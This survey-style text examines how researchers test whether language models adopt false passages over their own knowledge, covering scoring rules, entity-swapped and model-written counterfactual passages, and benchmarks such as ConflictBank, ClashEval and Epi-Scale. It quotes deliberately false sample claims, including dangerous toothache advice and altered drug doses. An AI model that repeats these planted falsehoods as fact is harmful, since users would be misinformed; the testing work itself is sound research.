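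A rule looser than exact match can accept wrong answers. *Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint* (2024) calls exact match excessively rigid. It used a threshold of 0.5 on F1, a measure of word overlap between two answers, to sort questions by whether the model could answer them closed-book. "Amsterdam" scores 0.67 against "New Amsterdam" and passes, as it should. But "New York" scores exactly 0.5 against "New Amsterdam", so a rule that accepts 0.5 would count two different names as the same answer.

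Accepting listed alternative names is safer, though it may have little effect on scores. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) gave models evidence for one answer and a chain of reasoning for another. Removing the alternative names changed the measured shares by at most 1.8 percentage points, but this reversed one comparison, for the small model Qwen3-4B on one question set.

Many programs simply check whether the expected answer appears anywhere in the reply. This works badly when a model discusses the conflict between the passage and its memory. For example, a search for "Taiwan" would count "The passage says Taiwan, but the United States fought Germany" as following the passage, even though the model rejected it. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) reduces this error by labeling replies as memory only, context only, both or neither, and keeps all four in the denominator.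 The reply above would count as "both", but "The passage is wrong about Taiwan" would still count as "context only" because it mentions Taiwan and not Germany.

Replies such as "According to the document, the answer is Taiwan" are harder to score because they accurately report the passage without showing whether the model accepts it. A string match counts them as following the context, and so would most human readers. But a tester interested in belief should keep them separate from a plain "Taiwan", since the model has attributed the claim to the document. In a two-option test like RECALL, the model can't make this distinction.

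A language model acting as judge can read whole sentences, but its own parametric knowledge can influence its scoring. *Task Matters* examined this with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as the judge. One passage claimed that people can treat a toothache at home by sanding down the decayed part of the tooth and applying motor oil. The question was whether home treatment is possible, and the expected answer was yes. The tested model replied that most sudden tooth pain is easy to treat at home and repeated the passage's advice. GPT-4o marked the reply incorrect because the advice was dangerous, although it was instructed to compare the reply with the expected answer.

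The team measured the problem on 50 examples with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Two human annotators reached 0.90 with each other, while GPT-4o averaged 0.79 with the humans. The sample is small: if chance agreement were 50 percent, the humans would have disagreed with each other on two or three examples, and GPT-4o would have disagreed with them on about five. The direction of the error is more worrying than its size, because a judge that rejects faithful answers for being false makes context reliance look lower on the false passages that the test is about.

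One possible remedy is to ask the judge which answer a reply gives instead of whether the reply is correct. *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* gave a judge both candidate answers, but not the program's label, and had it choose among the same four labels. On 100 replies per dataset, its totals were close to those from string matching. Similar totals don't prove that the two methods agreed on each reply, because errors in opposite directions can cancel out.

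*Task Matters* avoided the judge by switching most of its tasks to multiple choice. The model first writes an explanation and then picks one of four options, and a program can score that choice without interpreting prose. However, a score can then reflect trouble with the format, as may have happened with Mistral-7B.

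## Passages made by swapping names, dates and numbers

Any score for context reliance depends on the false passage that the tester supplies. According to the survey by Shaier and colleagues, the most popular way to make one is to edit a true passage. Entity substitution does this by replacing the answer with another name, date or number, as when Germany was changed to Taiwan in the sentence about the First World War.

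### How the editing works

Longpre and colleagues started from collections of questions, each paired with a passage and a correct answer. A program kept only the questions whose answer was a person, date, number, organisation or place. It then replaced every mention of the answer in the passage with a substitute, which became the new expected answer to the unchanged question.

The team chose substitutes in four ways. The question in the table is whom you meet at the gates of heaven, and in the original passage Saint Peter guards them.

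| Policy | Source of the substitute | New guard | Fluent | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same type | Another answer of the same type from the same question set | Mary Quant | 84% | 82% |
| Popularity | Any entity of the same type, within a chosen range of Wikipedia page views | John Wayne | 98% | 87% |
| Type swap | An answer of a different type from the same question set | The United Nations | 16% | Not rated |
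| Alias | Another name for the same entity | Simon Peter | 86% | 80% |
| No change | | Saint Peter | 98% | 91% |

The researchers rated 80 to 100 passages per policy themselves. For correctness, they highlighted the words in the passage that answered the question and checked whether those matched the expected answer. For fluency, they judged whether the substitute was grammatical in its sentence, and about one same-type swap in six was not. With samples this small, the difference between 84 and 86 percent means little, but the one between 84 and 98 percent is probably real.

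Neither rating covers plausibility. "Guarded by Mary Quant" is good English, and it clearly answers the question, but Quant was a fashion designer.

Type swaps test how a model handles nonsense, and popularity swaps test whether it accepts a famous name more readily than an obscure one. Alias swaps serve as a control because they change the wording but not the facts. If a model's answer goes wrong after an alias swap, the cause cannot be a contradiction.

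### Answers learned in training

Longpre and colleagues further trained T5, a 2019 language model, to answer questions from a passage. They trained some versions on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into Google, and others on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles. Each training question came with the passage that a search component ranked highest, which did not always contain the answer. In the test, the model received a passage known to contain the answer, either intact or edited. The researchers counted only questions that the model had answered correctly from the intact passage.

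After same-type swaps, the model trained on Natural Questions rarely gave the substitute on more than half of questions. It gave the original answer on up to 20 percent of questions, and the model trained on NewsQA did so on up to 75 percent. The remaining answers matched neither the substitute nor the original.

The memorization ratio (memory answers as a share of memory and context answers combined) depended heavily on whether the answer had appeared in training. For the version trained on Natural Questions, the ratio was 29.5 percent on questions from the training set, 27.1 percent on new questions whose answers had appeared in training, and 1.5 percent on new questions whose answers had not. The model's memory answers were mostly ones it had learned to give to questions of this kind.

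Larger models were more likely to give the original answer instead of the substitute in the passage. Across four sizes of T5, from 60 million to 11 billion parameters, the ratio rose from under 15 percent to at least 50 percent on questions whose answers were familiar from training. On these familiar questions, models followed the passage more often when the substitute was a famous person. When a type swap replaced a number or date with a word, the model still gave the original answer to familiar questions at least 83 percent of the time.

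Training on poor passages also raised the ratio. A model that often trains on passages without the answer learns to produce the answer from its weights. Longpre and colleagues therefore added same-type swaps of every training passage that contained the answer, which enlarged the training set by about a quarter. The ratio on the training questions fell from 29.5 to 2.6 percent. On unaltered passages, accuracy rose by 7 percentage points for new questions with unfamiliar answers and by 4 points for NewsQA, but on the training questions it fell from 70.9 to 64.9 percent. The added passages nearly removed the behaviour, which suggests that it came from training and not from a fixed limit on what such models can do with a passage.

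### More passages, two answers and larger models

The original experiment gave a model one passage at a time, but search systems usually return many. Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, repeated the experiment with Fusion-in-Decoder, a T5-based system that can read up to 100 passages per question. They replaced every mention of the answer in all the passages with a random entity of the same type.

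On Natural Questions, the memorization ratio was 14.1 percent for a version trained and tested with one passage, and 3.6 percent for a version trained and tested with 100. The single training passage contained the answer less than half the time, while the set of 100 contained it 89 percent of the time. On TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, the ratio fell from 34.8 to 8.5 percent. The number of passages used in training mattered more than the number used in testing, since the version trained with 100 passages had a ratio of only 1.5 percent on Natural Questions when tested with one. Filtering left each version with a somewhat different set of questions, so the smaller differences mean little.

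To imitate a search that returns conflicting documents, Chen and colleagues also changed only a random half of the passages that contained the answer. The model then gave the original answer on 52 percent of Natural Questions and the substitute on 25 percent. For TriviaQA, the figures were 59 and 15 percent. The researchers concluded that the model used parametric knowledge to break ties. The model may also have favored the original answer because only the unedited passages had details that fitted their answer.

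Aharoni, Neeman and colleagues (2022) also used swapped passages in *DisentQA*, to train T5 to give two answers to every question, one from the passage and one from its own memory. The training data mixed intact passages, same-type swaps, irrelevant passages and empty ones. Given a passage in which the actor Freddie Highmore takes the first steps on the moon, the trained model gave Highmore as the passage's answer and Neil Armstrong as its own.

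On 1,365 questions with swapped passages, the model's answer from the passage was correct 84.9 percent of the time, compared with 66.8 percent for a T5 model trained only on intact passages. The model's two answers, one from the passage and one from memory, were identical in 18 percent of cases. That figure was at least 92 percent for models trained to give two answers but without the swapped passages, or without the irrelevant and empty ones. The model still sometimes failed to separate the two. When Robert Remak replaced Sigmund Freud in a text about the founding of psychoanalysis, the model gave Remak as both answers.

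Si, Gan and colleagues (2022), in *Prompting GPT-3 To Be Reliable*, ran the test on much larger models that had no special training on these questions. They first asked each question closed-book and kept those the model answered correctly, which left 21,188 from Natural Questions for their main model. Then they added a swapped passage to each remaining question. The table compares the results with those of a T5 model from Longpre and colleagues.

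| Model | Kept the original answer | Gave the substitute | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 (770 million parameters) | 20% | 33% | 47% |
| Text-Curie-001 (6.7 billion) | 14.8% | 40.0% | 45.2% |
| Text-Davinci-001 (175 billion) | 7.2% | 57.9% | 34.9% |
| Code-Davinci-002 | 4.5% | 85.4% | 10.2% |

Size had the opposite effect here, with the 175-billion-parameter model keeping the original answer half as often as the smaller Curie. The two studies are compatible because they tested size under different conditions. The T5 models had practised the answers in training, and the larger ones had learned them better. The GPT-3 models read 16 worked examples in the prompt before each question, each showing a swapped passage followed by the swapped answer. A larger model may be better at inferring from such examples that it should answer from the passage even when the passage is wrong. The 85 percent figure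 therefore describes the model's behaviour when the prompt demonstrates the task, and is weak evidence of how it would treat a false document without such examples.

### Swapped passages and recent models

Researchers still use the original swapped questions, under the name NQ-Swap. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) gave them to 13 models that accept both text and images, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They kept a question only if the model gave the same closed-book answer in all five attempts. Each model then read the contradicting passage either as text or as a picture of that text. They counted a model as following the passage only if it gave the passage's answer three times in a row.

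By the paper's measure of the gap, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the picture about 1.6 times as often as the text. GPT-5.4 followed the picture only about 8 percent more often, and GPT-4o, from 2024, followed the text about a third more often. The wording was identical in both versions, so the content of the passage cannot explain the differences. The results do not give a simple rate at which these models follow swapped passages. The closest figures for that rate are still Jeripity Venkata's, which come from single contradicting sentences.

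*Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* also uses NQ-Swap, and compares each question with no passage, with the original passage, with the swapped passage and, as a control, with the original passage from the next question in the set. The prompt contains only the passage, the question and the word "Answer", so it does not specify whether the model should give the passage's answer or the true one.

Some teams now have a language model do the swapping. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) uses one prompt to get a list of the entities in a piece of evidence that affect the verdict on a claim, and another to get a different entity of a similar type. In its example, about American air strikes on Yemen in 2025, Yemen becomes Oman, March 2025 becomes March 2026, and "Donald Trump's second term" becomes "Joe Biden's second term".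 Changing several entities removes some of the clues to the original event, but here it also adds a reason to doubt the passage, because Biden never had a second term.

*Judging Against the Reference* (2026) swapped the reference answers given to 13 model judges, including GPT-5, either at random or for plausible alternatives. In one setting, the judges' accuracy dropped by about 60 percentage points because they sometimes relied on their own knowledge instead of the reference answers.

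### What the edit leaves behind

In a passage from the training data for DisentQA, the sentence about Ukraine's borders became "Brazil borders with seven countries: Poland, Slovakia, Hungary, Romania, Moldova, Russia and Belarus." The question is which country borders both Belarus and Romania. The rest of the sentence still describes Ukraine, so anyone who knows some geography can work out which country the original sentence named.

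This leftover evidence can change what a test measures. When Aharoni and colleagues asked their two-answer model for the answer from its own memory, it was right 31.1 percent of the time with no passage and 44.7 percent of the time with a swapped one, on the same questions. A passage that names the wrong answer should not help a model that is using only its memory, and the researchers suggest that the model had learned to use "hints" in the edited text. On questions whose answers had not appeared in training, the model still did better with a swapped passage, at 12.7 percent against 7.4 percent with none.

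A model that answers "Ukraine" to the altered passage may therefore have read it closely. The usual scoring counts that answer as memory, as it does answers from models that ignored the passage. The model still needs some knowledge from its weights, such as where Poland is, but it may not have been able to name Ukraine without the list of neighbours. In such a case, a high memorization ratio would indicate more attention to the context.

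The editing program can damage the text in other ways. *Faithfulness-QA* (Ju, Wang and Zhang, 2026) describes a passage about the actor David Soul in which "Amritsar" replaced "Chicago". In the edited text, he was born in "Amritsar, Illinois", and the Chicago White Sox became the Amritsar White Sox. The program replaces every exact match of a name, so it changed the team's name even though the question was not about the team. It would also miss shorter forms of a name. If a passage names Saint Bernadette Soubirous once and then calls her Bernadette, only the full name changes. Pronouns stay the same, so when a man's name replaces a woman's, the next sentence can still call him "she".

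Ju and colleagues ran automatic checks on 200 passages and found no failures. The checks tested whether the new name was present, the old one was gone and the length was reasonable, but Ju and colleagues say they do not assess fluency or naturalness. One example in the paper asks which island group uses the rufiyaa as its currency. The expected answer is Sri Lanka, but the edited passage as printed still names the Maldives. This may be an error in the table, but the audit would not have caught it, because all 200 passages came from the other of the two source collections.

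Broken text can also cause wrong answers that have nothing to do with memory. Longpre and colleagues tested a model that can only select words from the passage, so it could not return an original answer that the edit had removed. On questions it had answered correctly before the edit, it still chose something other than the substitute at least 15 percent of the time. They attributed this to uncertainty caused by the conflict, but the T5 model also gave "other" answers at least 15 percent of the time after alias swaps, which create no conflict. Strict scoring explains part of this, because 40 percent of the alias cases that the team inspected were versions of the original answer. The remaining cases suggest that the edit itself causes some of the wrong answers. Shaier and colleagues similarly note that substitution may have damaged the grammar in earlier work, where models scored 3 to 4 points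 lower on passages with conflicting entities.

### When rejecting the passage makes sense

Even a grammatical swap can produce a claim that no informed reader would accept. One of the edited passages from Longpre and colleagues says that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", and another describes the "His Airness River". Of the 40 "other" answers to type swaps that the team examined, 26 were made up and appeared nowhere in the passage. For example, when asked what El Pollo Loco means, the model replied "the oiled bird", which is wrong but closer to a translation than "Chile".

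Whether to believe a surprising document depends on how likely its claim is and how often documents are wrong. Suppose a reader thinks there is one chance in a million that Brazil borders Poland, and that one document in a thousand would contain this particular mistake. The mistake is then about a thousand times more likely than the claim, so the reader should keep the answer "Ukraine". The same reader may be only 90 percent sure which college a minor actor attended. If a document names a different college, and one in a thousand would do so by mistake, the reader should compare the 10 percent chance of having been wrong with the 0.09 percent chance of an error in the document. The document is about 110 times more likely to be right than wrong.

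Well-informed models will keep their answers when a test's passages contain claims like the one about Brazil. A tester might take this for a general reluctance to update, but the same models might accept a plausible correction straight away. This applies only to questions about the world, not about what the passage says.

Two results suggest that plausibility matters. When Chen and colleagues replaced the random substitutes with more realistic ones, taken from outdated text or from a different reading of the question, the model chose the original answer less often. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, on multiple-choice questions that all of them could answer without help, using passages from generated documents instead of swaps. The models chose the passage's answer in most cases, except on FaithEval,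 whose counterfactual passages contradict common sense or widely accepted facts. They were most easily misled on the psychology questions, where the false documents were written around a wrong option that a model had selected as the most believable. The question sets also differ in subject and difficulty, so plausibility may not explain the whole gap.

Letting a language model choose the substitute can make swaps less absurd. Shaier and colleagues blanked out the answer and had DistilBERT, a small model trained to fill gaps in text, suggest up to ten replacements. This should make the new word fit its sentence better, but it doesn't change the other details in the passage.

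### What a swapped passage can show

The main advantage of entity substitution is control. The edited passage has the same length, style, topic and source as the original, and differs only in the answer and any flaws the edit introduced. If a model answers correctly from the original and differently from the edited version, the edit caused the change. A passage written from scratch would differ in many other ways that could affect the answer.

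Swaps also make it fairly clear when an answer came from the passage rather than from the model's memory. If a passage about Lourdes says that the Virgin Mary appeared to Kiyomori in 1858, and a model asked about the event names Kiyomori, the name almost certainly came from the passage. The same inference would be unsafe with a true passage or a circulating myth, because the same claim may have been in the model's training data.

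The method also takes little computing power. Ju and colleagues produced 99,094 swapped passages in about five and a half hours on one machine without a graphics processor, enough to train models as well as test them. A tester can choose the type or fame of the substitute and keep everything else the same. But the method works only for a narrow range of questions. The program Ju and colleagues used failed on 43 percent of the questions it tried, most often because it could not recognise the answer as a name, date or number. The method cannot handle answers such as "yes", "because the bridge was closed" or "only with a permit".

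These properties make swaps useful for testing whether a system takes its answers from the documents in front of it, and whether a change in training, search quality or format affects this. The T5 results and the comparisons between text and pictures are strong evidence of this kind. But a high score for following swaps does not show that the model understood the passage. Chen and colleagues changed sentences so that they no longer supported any answer, for example from "the 1995 Bills won" to "the 1995 Bills did not win". When they negated every sentence that contained the answer, the model still gave the original answer 71 percent of the time. The same model gave the original answer only about 2 percent of the time when the answer was swapped out of all the passages, so it was probably picking a date from the text without understanding what the sentence said about it.

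Results from swaps also don't carry over reliably to conflicts that arise naturally. Chen and colleagues trained a separate program to detect when passages disagreed, so that the system could decline to answer. After training on swapped passages, it was right 98.6 percent of the time on others like them. It was right only 13.6 percent of the time on conflicts between valid answers to different readings of a question, and 28.6 percent of the time on conflicts between older and newer versions of Wikipedia. The Wikipedia test had only 110 examples, but the differences are too large to be due to chance.

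## Coherent fabricated passages

When a program swaps one name in a passage, the surrounding sentences often still point to the original name, as Ukraine's neighbours did in the sentence about Brazil. A tester can avoid this by having a language model write a whole passage supporting the false answer, so that the invented details agree with each other.

Xie and colleagues built their 2023 test this way after trying the older method on the same models. One of their swapped passages named London as the capital of the USA but still mentioned the Washington Monument in the same sentence. ChatGPT answered Washington, D.C., when asked for the capital. ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 kept their prior answers especially often on such passages, and the researchers suspected the leftover details were the reason.

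### How a model writes the evidence

The team started with the closed-book answers of eight models and picked an answer to each question that differed from the model's. For PopQA, they used an entity that fills the same role in another question, such as another composer. For StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that take several steps of reasoning, they reversed the answer. They then gave ChatGPT the new claim and asked for a short piece of supporting evidence that was "as realistic as possible", allowing it to invent content.

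When asked who composed the opera *Orlando finto pazzo*, the model answered Vivaldi. The new claim replaced him with Yasunori Mitsuda, a video game composer. ChatGPT wrote that an opera director had approached Mitsuda, that he spent several months studying Italian opera, and that the work opened at La Scala in Milan in 2019. Simply replacing Vivaldi's name with Mitsuda's would have left the premiere in Venice in 1714.

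ChatGPT could also write a passage that didn't support its claim. To catch these, the team used the same entailment checker that it had run on the background the models wrote for their own answers. The checker was right on 99 percent of the 200 examples that the researchers judged by hand. Removing unsupported claims cut the number of PopQA questions by about a sixth for GPT-4 and by nearly half for Vicuna-7B, a small open model.

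A passage can pass this check without being persuasive. One passage in the final set claims that selfies are more dangerous than the plague in modern times, but compares 259 deaths from selfies with 200 million from the plague in the fourteenth century.

Some of the contradicting passages argued for the correct answer. When a model's closed-book answer was wrong, the researchers used the correct answer from PopQA in the passage. Before filtering, ChatGPT had answered 44 percent of the PopQA questions wrongly and GPT-4 49 percent, so perhaps almost half of the passages that contradicted GPT-4 were corrections. Any adoption rate for the whole set therefore combines accepted falsehoods with accepted corrections.

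### One passage, then two

Each model then chose between its prior answer, the new answer and "Uncertain". The models usually gave up their prior answers when all the evidence contradicted those answers. With two generated passages both supporting the new answer, the memorization ratio on PopQA was 3.7 percent for ChatGPT and 8.9 percent for GPT-4. These models date from 2023, but Luo and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 also chose the answer in a generated document most of the time.

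The team read 50 cases in which a model did not follow the single passage. They attributed 34 of them to an ambiguous passage, a claim that contradicted common sense (such as black snow), or a question that revealed its own answer. For example, one question asked what sport "EuroBasket 1953" plays, and the passage supporting cycling claimed only that the event had also included a cycling competition.

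When one passage supported the prior answer and another contradicted it, the models kept their prior answers more often, and the memorization ratio rose to 43.0 percent for ChatGPT and 65.4 percent for GPT-4. Xie and colleagues call this confirmation bias, a tendency to favour evidence that agrees with existing beliefs. But a reader with no preference would have a ratio of 50 percent, so ChatGPT leaned slightly towards the contradicting passage. Only GPT-4 clearly favoured its prior answer, choosing it about 80 percent of the time on questions about the most popular subjects.

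A second experiment gives better evidence of bias in ChatGPT. The researchers replaced one of the two passages with its bare answer and left the other intact. When they shortened the passage for the prior answer, ChatGPT chose that answer about as often as before (43.9 percent of the time, compared with 42.7 percent). When they shortened the contradicting passage, the share choosing its answer fell from 56.7 to 18.8 percent. ChatGPT therefore relied on the supporting text much more for unfamiliar claims than for familiar ones.

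The presentation of the evidence also affected ChatGPT's choices. ChatGPT chose its prior answer 46.3 percent of the time when the passage supporting it came first and 40.0 percent when that passage came second. On StrategyQA, splitting one side's evidence into separate facts made ChatGPT switch to the side whose passage was left intact in 38.2 percent of cases.

### Errors of different sizes

A test that uses one false answer per question cannot show whether a model would accept a small error but reject a large one. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) varied the size of the error. They collected nearly 1,300 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places, each with a real document that contains the answer. They then changed the answer in the document by set amounts, scaling doses, records and news figures from a tenth of the original to ten times it and moving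 years by up to a century. For names and places, a language model wrote a slight variation, a fictitious name and a comical one, so Miami became Fort Lauderdale, Marisole or Miameme.

The document is mostly real, so the method falls between a swap and a generated passage. The set also includes cases where the document is right and the model is wrong, because a model that always ignored its documents would otherwise get a perfect score. The table shows both kinds of case for six models available in 2024.

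| Model | Document wrong, model right: kept its answer | Document wrong, model right: adopted the error | Document right, model wrong: adopted the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 59% | 31% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet | 44% | 40% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | 49% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 61% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 24% | 63% | 84% |
| Llama 3 | 21% | 53% | 79% |

Claude Opus and GPT-4o accepted corrections equally often, but GPT-4o accepted about twice as many errors. A test with only false documents would have shown that Claude Opus resisted them more often, but not whether it also resisted corrections. The paper reports a "context bias" of 30.4 percent for GPT-4o, half of the 60.8 percent underlying the table. The reported bias is half the underlying figure for every model, apparently because it also counts the cases where the document was right.

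Models adopted an altered value less often the further it was from the original. For errors of the same size, Claude Opus adopted the altered value 30 percent less often than GPT-4o. One question asks for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, a drug used to treat agitation. The document gives 30 milligrams, but GPT-4o answered 20 without seeing it. When shown the document, GPT-4o accepted the true figure and an altered figure of 45, but rejected 3, 12 and 300. It rejected 12 even though 12 is closer than 45 to its own answer of 20, so the tendency to reject larger errors doesn't hold for every question.

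Plain copying does not easily explain this selectivity, since a model that only repeated the number in the document would have answered 300. The selectivity also means that the model is most likely to accept believable errors, which could be the more dangerous ones in a medical document.

A model that rejects the altered value doesn't always keep its prior answer. GPT-4o answered Kharkiv when asked closed-book where Ivan Rybovalov was born. When the document gave his birthplace as "Simpsonsopolis", the model answered Simferopol, which is correct. The comical name may have cued the real one, or another part of the document may have pointed to it. A graded alteration, like a swap, can therefore leave clues.

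Wu and colleagues also compared adoption with the model's confidence, measured as the average probability of the tokens in its closed-book answer. For each 10-point rise in confidence, adoption fell by 1 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the subject. At that rate, going from zero to full confidence would lower adoption by at most 45 points.

Confidence in this sense is only a rough measure of knowledge. Llama 3 gave its closed-book answers an average probability of 73 percent, but only 23 percent of them were correct. Still, when the researchers used GPT-4o's closed-book answer wherever its confidence ranked higher than that of its answer with the document, accuracy rose from 61.5 to 75.4 percent. However, GPT-4o also wrongly kept its prior answer more often, in 8.5 percent of all cases, up from 2.1 percent.

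GPT-4o adopted the error 58 percent of the time when given only the altered document, but 38 percent of the time when given four more documents on similar topics. A test with a single false document may therefore overstate how often a model repeats errors when a search returns several documents. However, the extra documents also made GPT-4o's answers slightly less accurate when the main document was correct.

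The researchers warn that their set contains far more errors than ordinary documents, so rates measured on it are not estimates for real use. The set also has some unintended errors, because a language model wrote the questions. One example gives 49.45 seconds as the true Olympic record for 10,000 metres of speed skating, which would require a speed of more than 700 kilometres an hour.

### ConflictBank

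*ConflictBank* applies the generation method on a much larger scale. Its team took 2.9 million facts from Wikidata, replaced one entity in each, and had Llama 3 70B write supporting evidence in the style of Wikipedia, a book or a news report. After automatic checks similar to those of Xie and colleagues, 7,453,853 pairs of claims and evidence remained, along with 553,117 questions.

The collection's example about the actress Anne Hathaway illustrates its three kinds of conflict. She won a Primetime Emmy Award, a television prize, for a voice role in *The Simpsons*. In the "misinformation" version, a news report announces that she has won the Hugo Award, a science fiction prize, for a novel. In the "temporal" version, she wins it on 20 April 2033. In the "semantic" version, the winner is a different Anne Hathaway, an American writer.

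None of these passages strictly contradicts the Emmy answer, because the question is "Which award did Anne Hathaway receive?" and one person can receive two awards. The temporal version describes an invented future event, so it does not test outdated facts, which were once true. A model that answers "Hugo Award" after reading about the writer may just have understood which Anne Hathaway the passage describes.

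The team tested 12 models from 2023 and 2024 on questions that each model had answered correctly both closed-book and with a true passage. When given one contradicting passage, Llama 2 70B had a memorization ratio of 9.5 percent for misinformation, 7.8 percent for temporal conflicts and 3.7 percent for semantic conflicts. The researchers conclude that models are more easily confused by conflicts that seem reasonable. A simpler explanation is that models give up a fact more readily when they can accept the passage without denying the fact.

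Another experiment has the same problem. The team added the year or a description of the person to the question, and gave the model both a true and an invented passage. A question about the awards of Anne Hathaway the writer is not about the actress, so only the invented passage can answer it. This could explain why the memorization ratio for Llama 3 70B fell from about 68 to 8 percent, which the team took as a sign that detailed text makes models trust outside evidence.

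For ordinary questions, *ConflictBank* supports the finding that a competing passage raises the memorization ratio. Every model was below 50 percent with one contradicting passage and above 50 percent, on average, with one supporting and one contradicting passage. With two passages, larger models had lower ratios, from 77 percent for the smallest Qwen1.5 to 60 percent for the largest. The order of the passages had a larger effect. Llama 2 70B kept its answer 93 percent of the time when the supporting passage was closest to the question, and 39 percent when the contradicting one was. ChatGPT favoured the first passage in the earlier study, so a tester cannot assume that every model favours the same position.

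### Epi-Scale

Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) introduced a smaller collection, Epi-Scale, in *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* and tested newer models on it. Epi-Scale has 2,250 questions and claims from three existing datasets, each paired with its original passage and an altered one. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the alterations, which fall into four groups: swapped entities, shifted dates, logical contradictions and distracting evidence. The score is the share of answers that are true, so following the altered passage normally counts as a mistake.

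| Alteration | Gemini 2.5 Flash, no passage | Gemini 2.5 Flash, altered passage |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped entity | 43.7% | 58.4% |
| Logical contradiction | 40.7% | 56.0% |
| Shifted date | 50.0% | 68.8% |
| Distracting evidence | 44.4% | 68.8% |
| Average | 44.7% | 63.0% |

Gemini was more accurate with the altered passages than with no passage, but less accurate than with the original passages (84.9 percent). Chen, Qian and colleagues explain that many alterations change one premise but leave other evidence for the true answer. Their scoring program may also have credited partial or hedged answers. The test was not limited to questions that Gemini could already answer. Without a passage, Gemini got more than half of the questions wrong, so it often had no correct answer for the altered passage to displace.

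The researchers checked 200 altered passages by hand and found a valid conflict in 92 percent of them. If that rate holds for the whole set, about 180 of the 2,250 passages do not test what they are meant to test. The team did not measure whether different checkers would have agreed. It also did not keep the individual judgments, so it could not recalculate the scores without the faulty passages.

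Prompts that told the model to look for conflicts raised its accuracy on the altered passages. A short instruction to prioritize well-established facts over the passage raised it to 73.5 percent. A five-step prompt, in which the model stated the passage's answer and its own before deciding, raised it to 78.1 percent. But the five-step prompt lowered accuracy on the original passages from 84.9 to 67.2 percent, so it also made the model reject correct passages more often.

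### How realistic the text is

Chen, Qian and colleagues warn that falsehoods written by language models often have lower perplexity and a more uniform vocabulary than human misinformation. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a language model, so low-perplexity text resembles what the model might write. This could make models more likely to accept a falsehood, or make the falsehood easier to recognise, but the paper doesn't test either possibility.

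*ConflictBank* uses three styles to add variety, but one model wrote all the passages. In the Hathaway example, the news report and both book passages name the same invented novel, "Stellar Echoes". People inventing the story independently would be unlikely to choose the same title.

To include material closer to real misinformation, Chen, Qian and colleagues also gave Gemini 500 questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, each with the misconception itself as the passage. Gemini answered 15 percent correctly. People do believe these claims, but the passages weren't written to spread them. The researchers didn't ask the same questions without the passages, so some of the wrong answers may come from misconceptions Gemini already had.

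A separate risk arises when one model does several jobs. In Epi-Scale, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the altered passages and answered the questions, and in one variant of the method it also judged whether a passage contradicted its answer. If the model has learned something false, a passage it writes to be false may actually be true, and it may then miss the mistake as a judge. It may also write the kind of falsehood that it tends to accept, which would make it look more easily misled than it would with someone else's text.

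The researchers say they cannot rule out such a bias. Three Claude models, which had no part in writing the passages, scored between 76 and 79 percent on them, while Gemini scored 63 percent. The gap could mean that Gemini is especially vulnerable to its own alterations, or that the Claude models knew more of the answers. These explanations are hard to separate without the Claude models' closed-book scores.

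Xie and colleagues found some evidence that which model writes a passage does not strongly affect how often models accept it. In a trial with 1,000 items, models accepted passages by ChatGPT and GPT-4 equally often. But both writers came from OpenAI, so the result may not hold for writers from different companies. A better design would have several models write passages and several others answer, and compare every pairing of writer and answerer.

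The model that writes the passages also influences which falsehoods enter the test. *ConflictBank* removed passages containing typical refusal phrases, such as "I apologize", which eliminated about 9 percent of the misinformation passages. The entailment check then removed passages that did not clearly support their claim. This check favours passages that state their claim outright, but a misleading post can work through implication, as the wording about arson arrests did in the bushfire posts.

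Generated passages still have advantages over swaps. Their details are consistent with the false answer, so a model is less likely to recover the original answer from leftover clues, such as a list of neighbours or a monument. They also work for yes/no questions, which swaps cannot handle. But they give the tester less control than swaps do. For example, ChatGPT tended to prefer the longer of two passages, so a difference in length alone could affect the result.

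Good writing doesn't make a false claim more plausible. In one of ChatGPT's passages, Néma, a town in Mauritania, is the capital of the Kingdom of France. The passage cites a French government website and describes a royal palace there, but anyone who knows the capital of France has good reason to reject it. *Task Matters* therefore varies plausibility separately from writing quality, using passages written to be more or less plausible.

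Checking prior knowledge also skews these tests towards facts that models know well. Xie and colleagues dropped questions on which a model changed its answer, and *ConflictBank* kept only questions that a model answered correctly. These filters remove subjects that a model knows poorly, where *ClashEval* suggests a false document would be most likely to change the model's answer.

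## Asking what the passage says or what is true

ChatGPT generated a passage in which Néma is the capital of France. If a tester asks "According to the passage, what is the capital of France?", the right answer is Néma, even if the reader doesn't believe it. If the tester asks only "What is the capital of France?", most people would want the answer Paris.

Reading-comprehension framing means that a prompt or task asks what the passage says, not what is true. A model that follows a false passage under this framing has understood the text and done what the prompt asked, so a high score measures reading and instruction-following. The model might accept every claim it reads, or it might reject the claim and still report it accurately. This is a problem when a tester treats the score as evidence of belief.

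### How the prompts are worded

Some prompts explicitly ask for what the passage says. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) tells models to answer "using only the information provided in the context". One school science question asks why a tree branch floats on water, and its passage contains invented evidence that wood is magnetic. The expected answer is "Wood is magnetic", and a model that chooses "Wood is buoyant" gets no credit. For other passages, the prompt tells the model to reply "unknown" if the answer is missing and "conflict" if the documents disagree, but it provides no such reply for a passage that is false.

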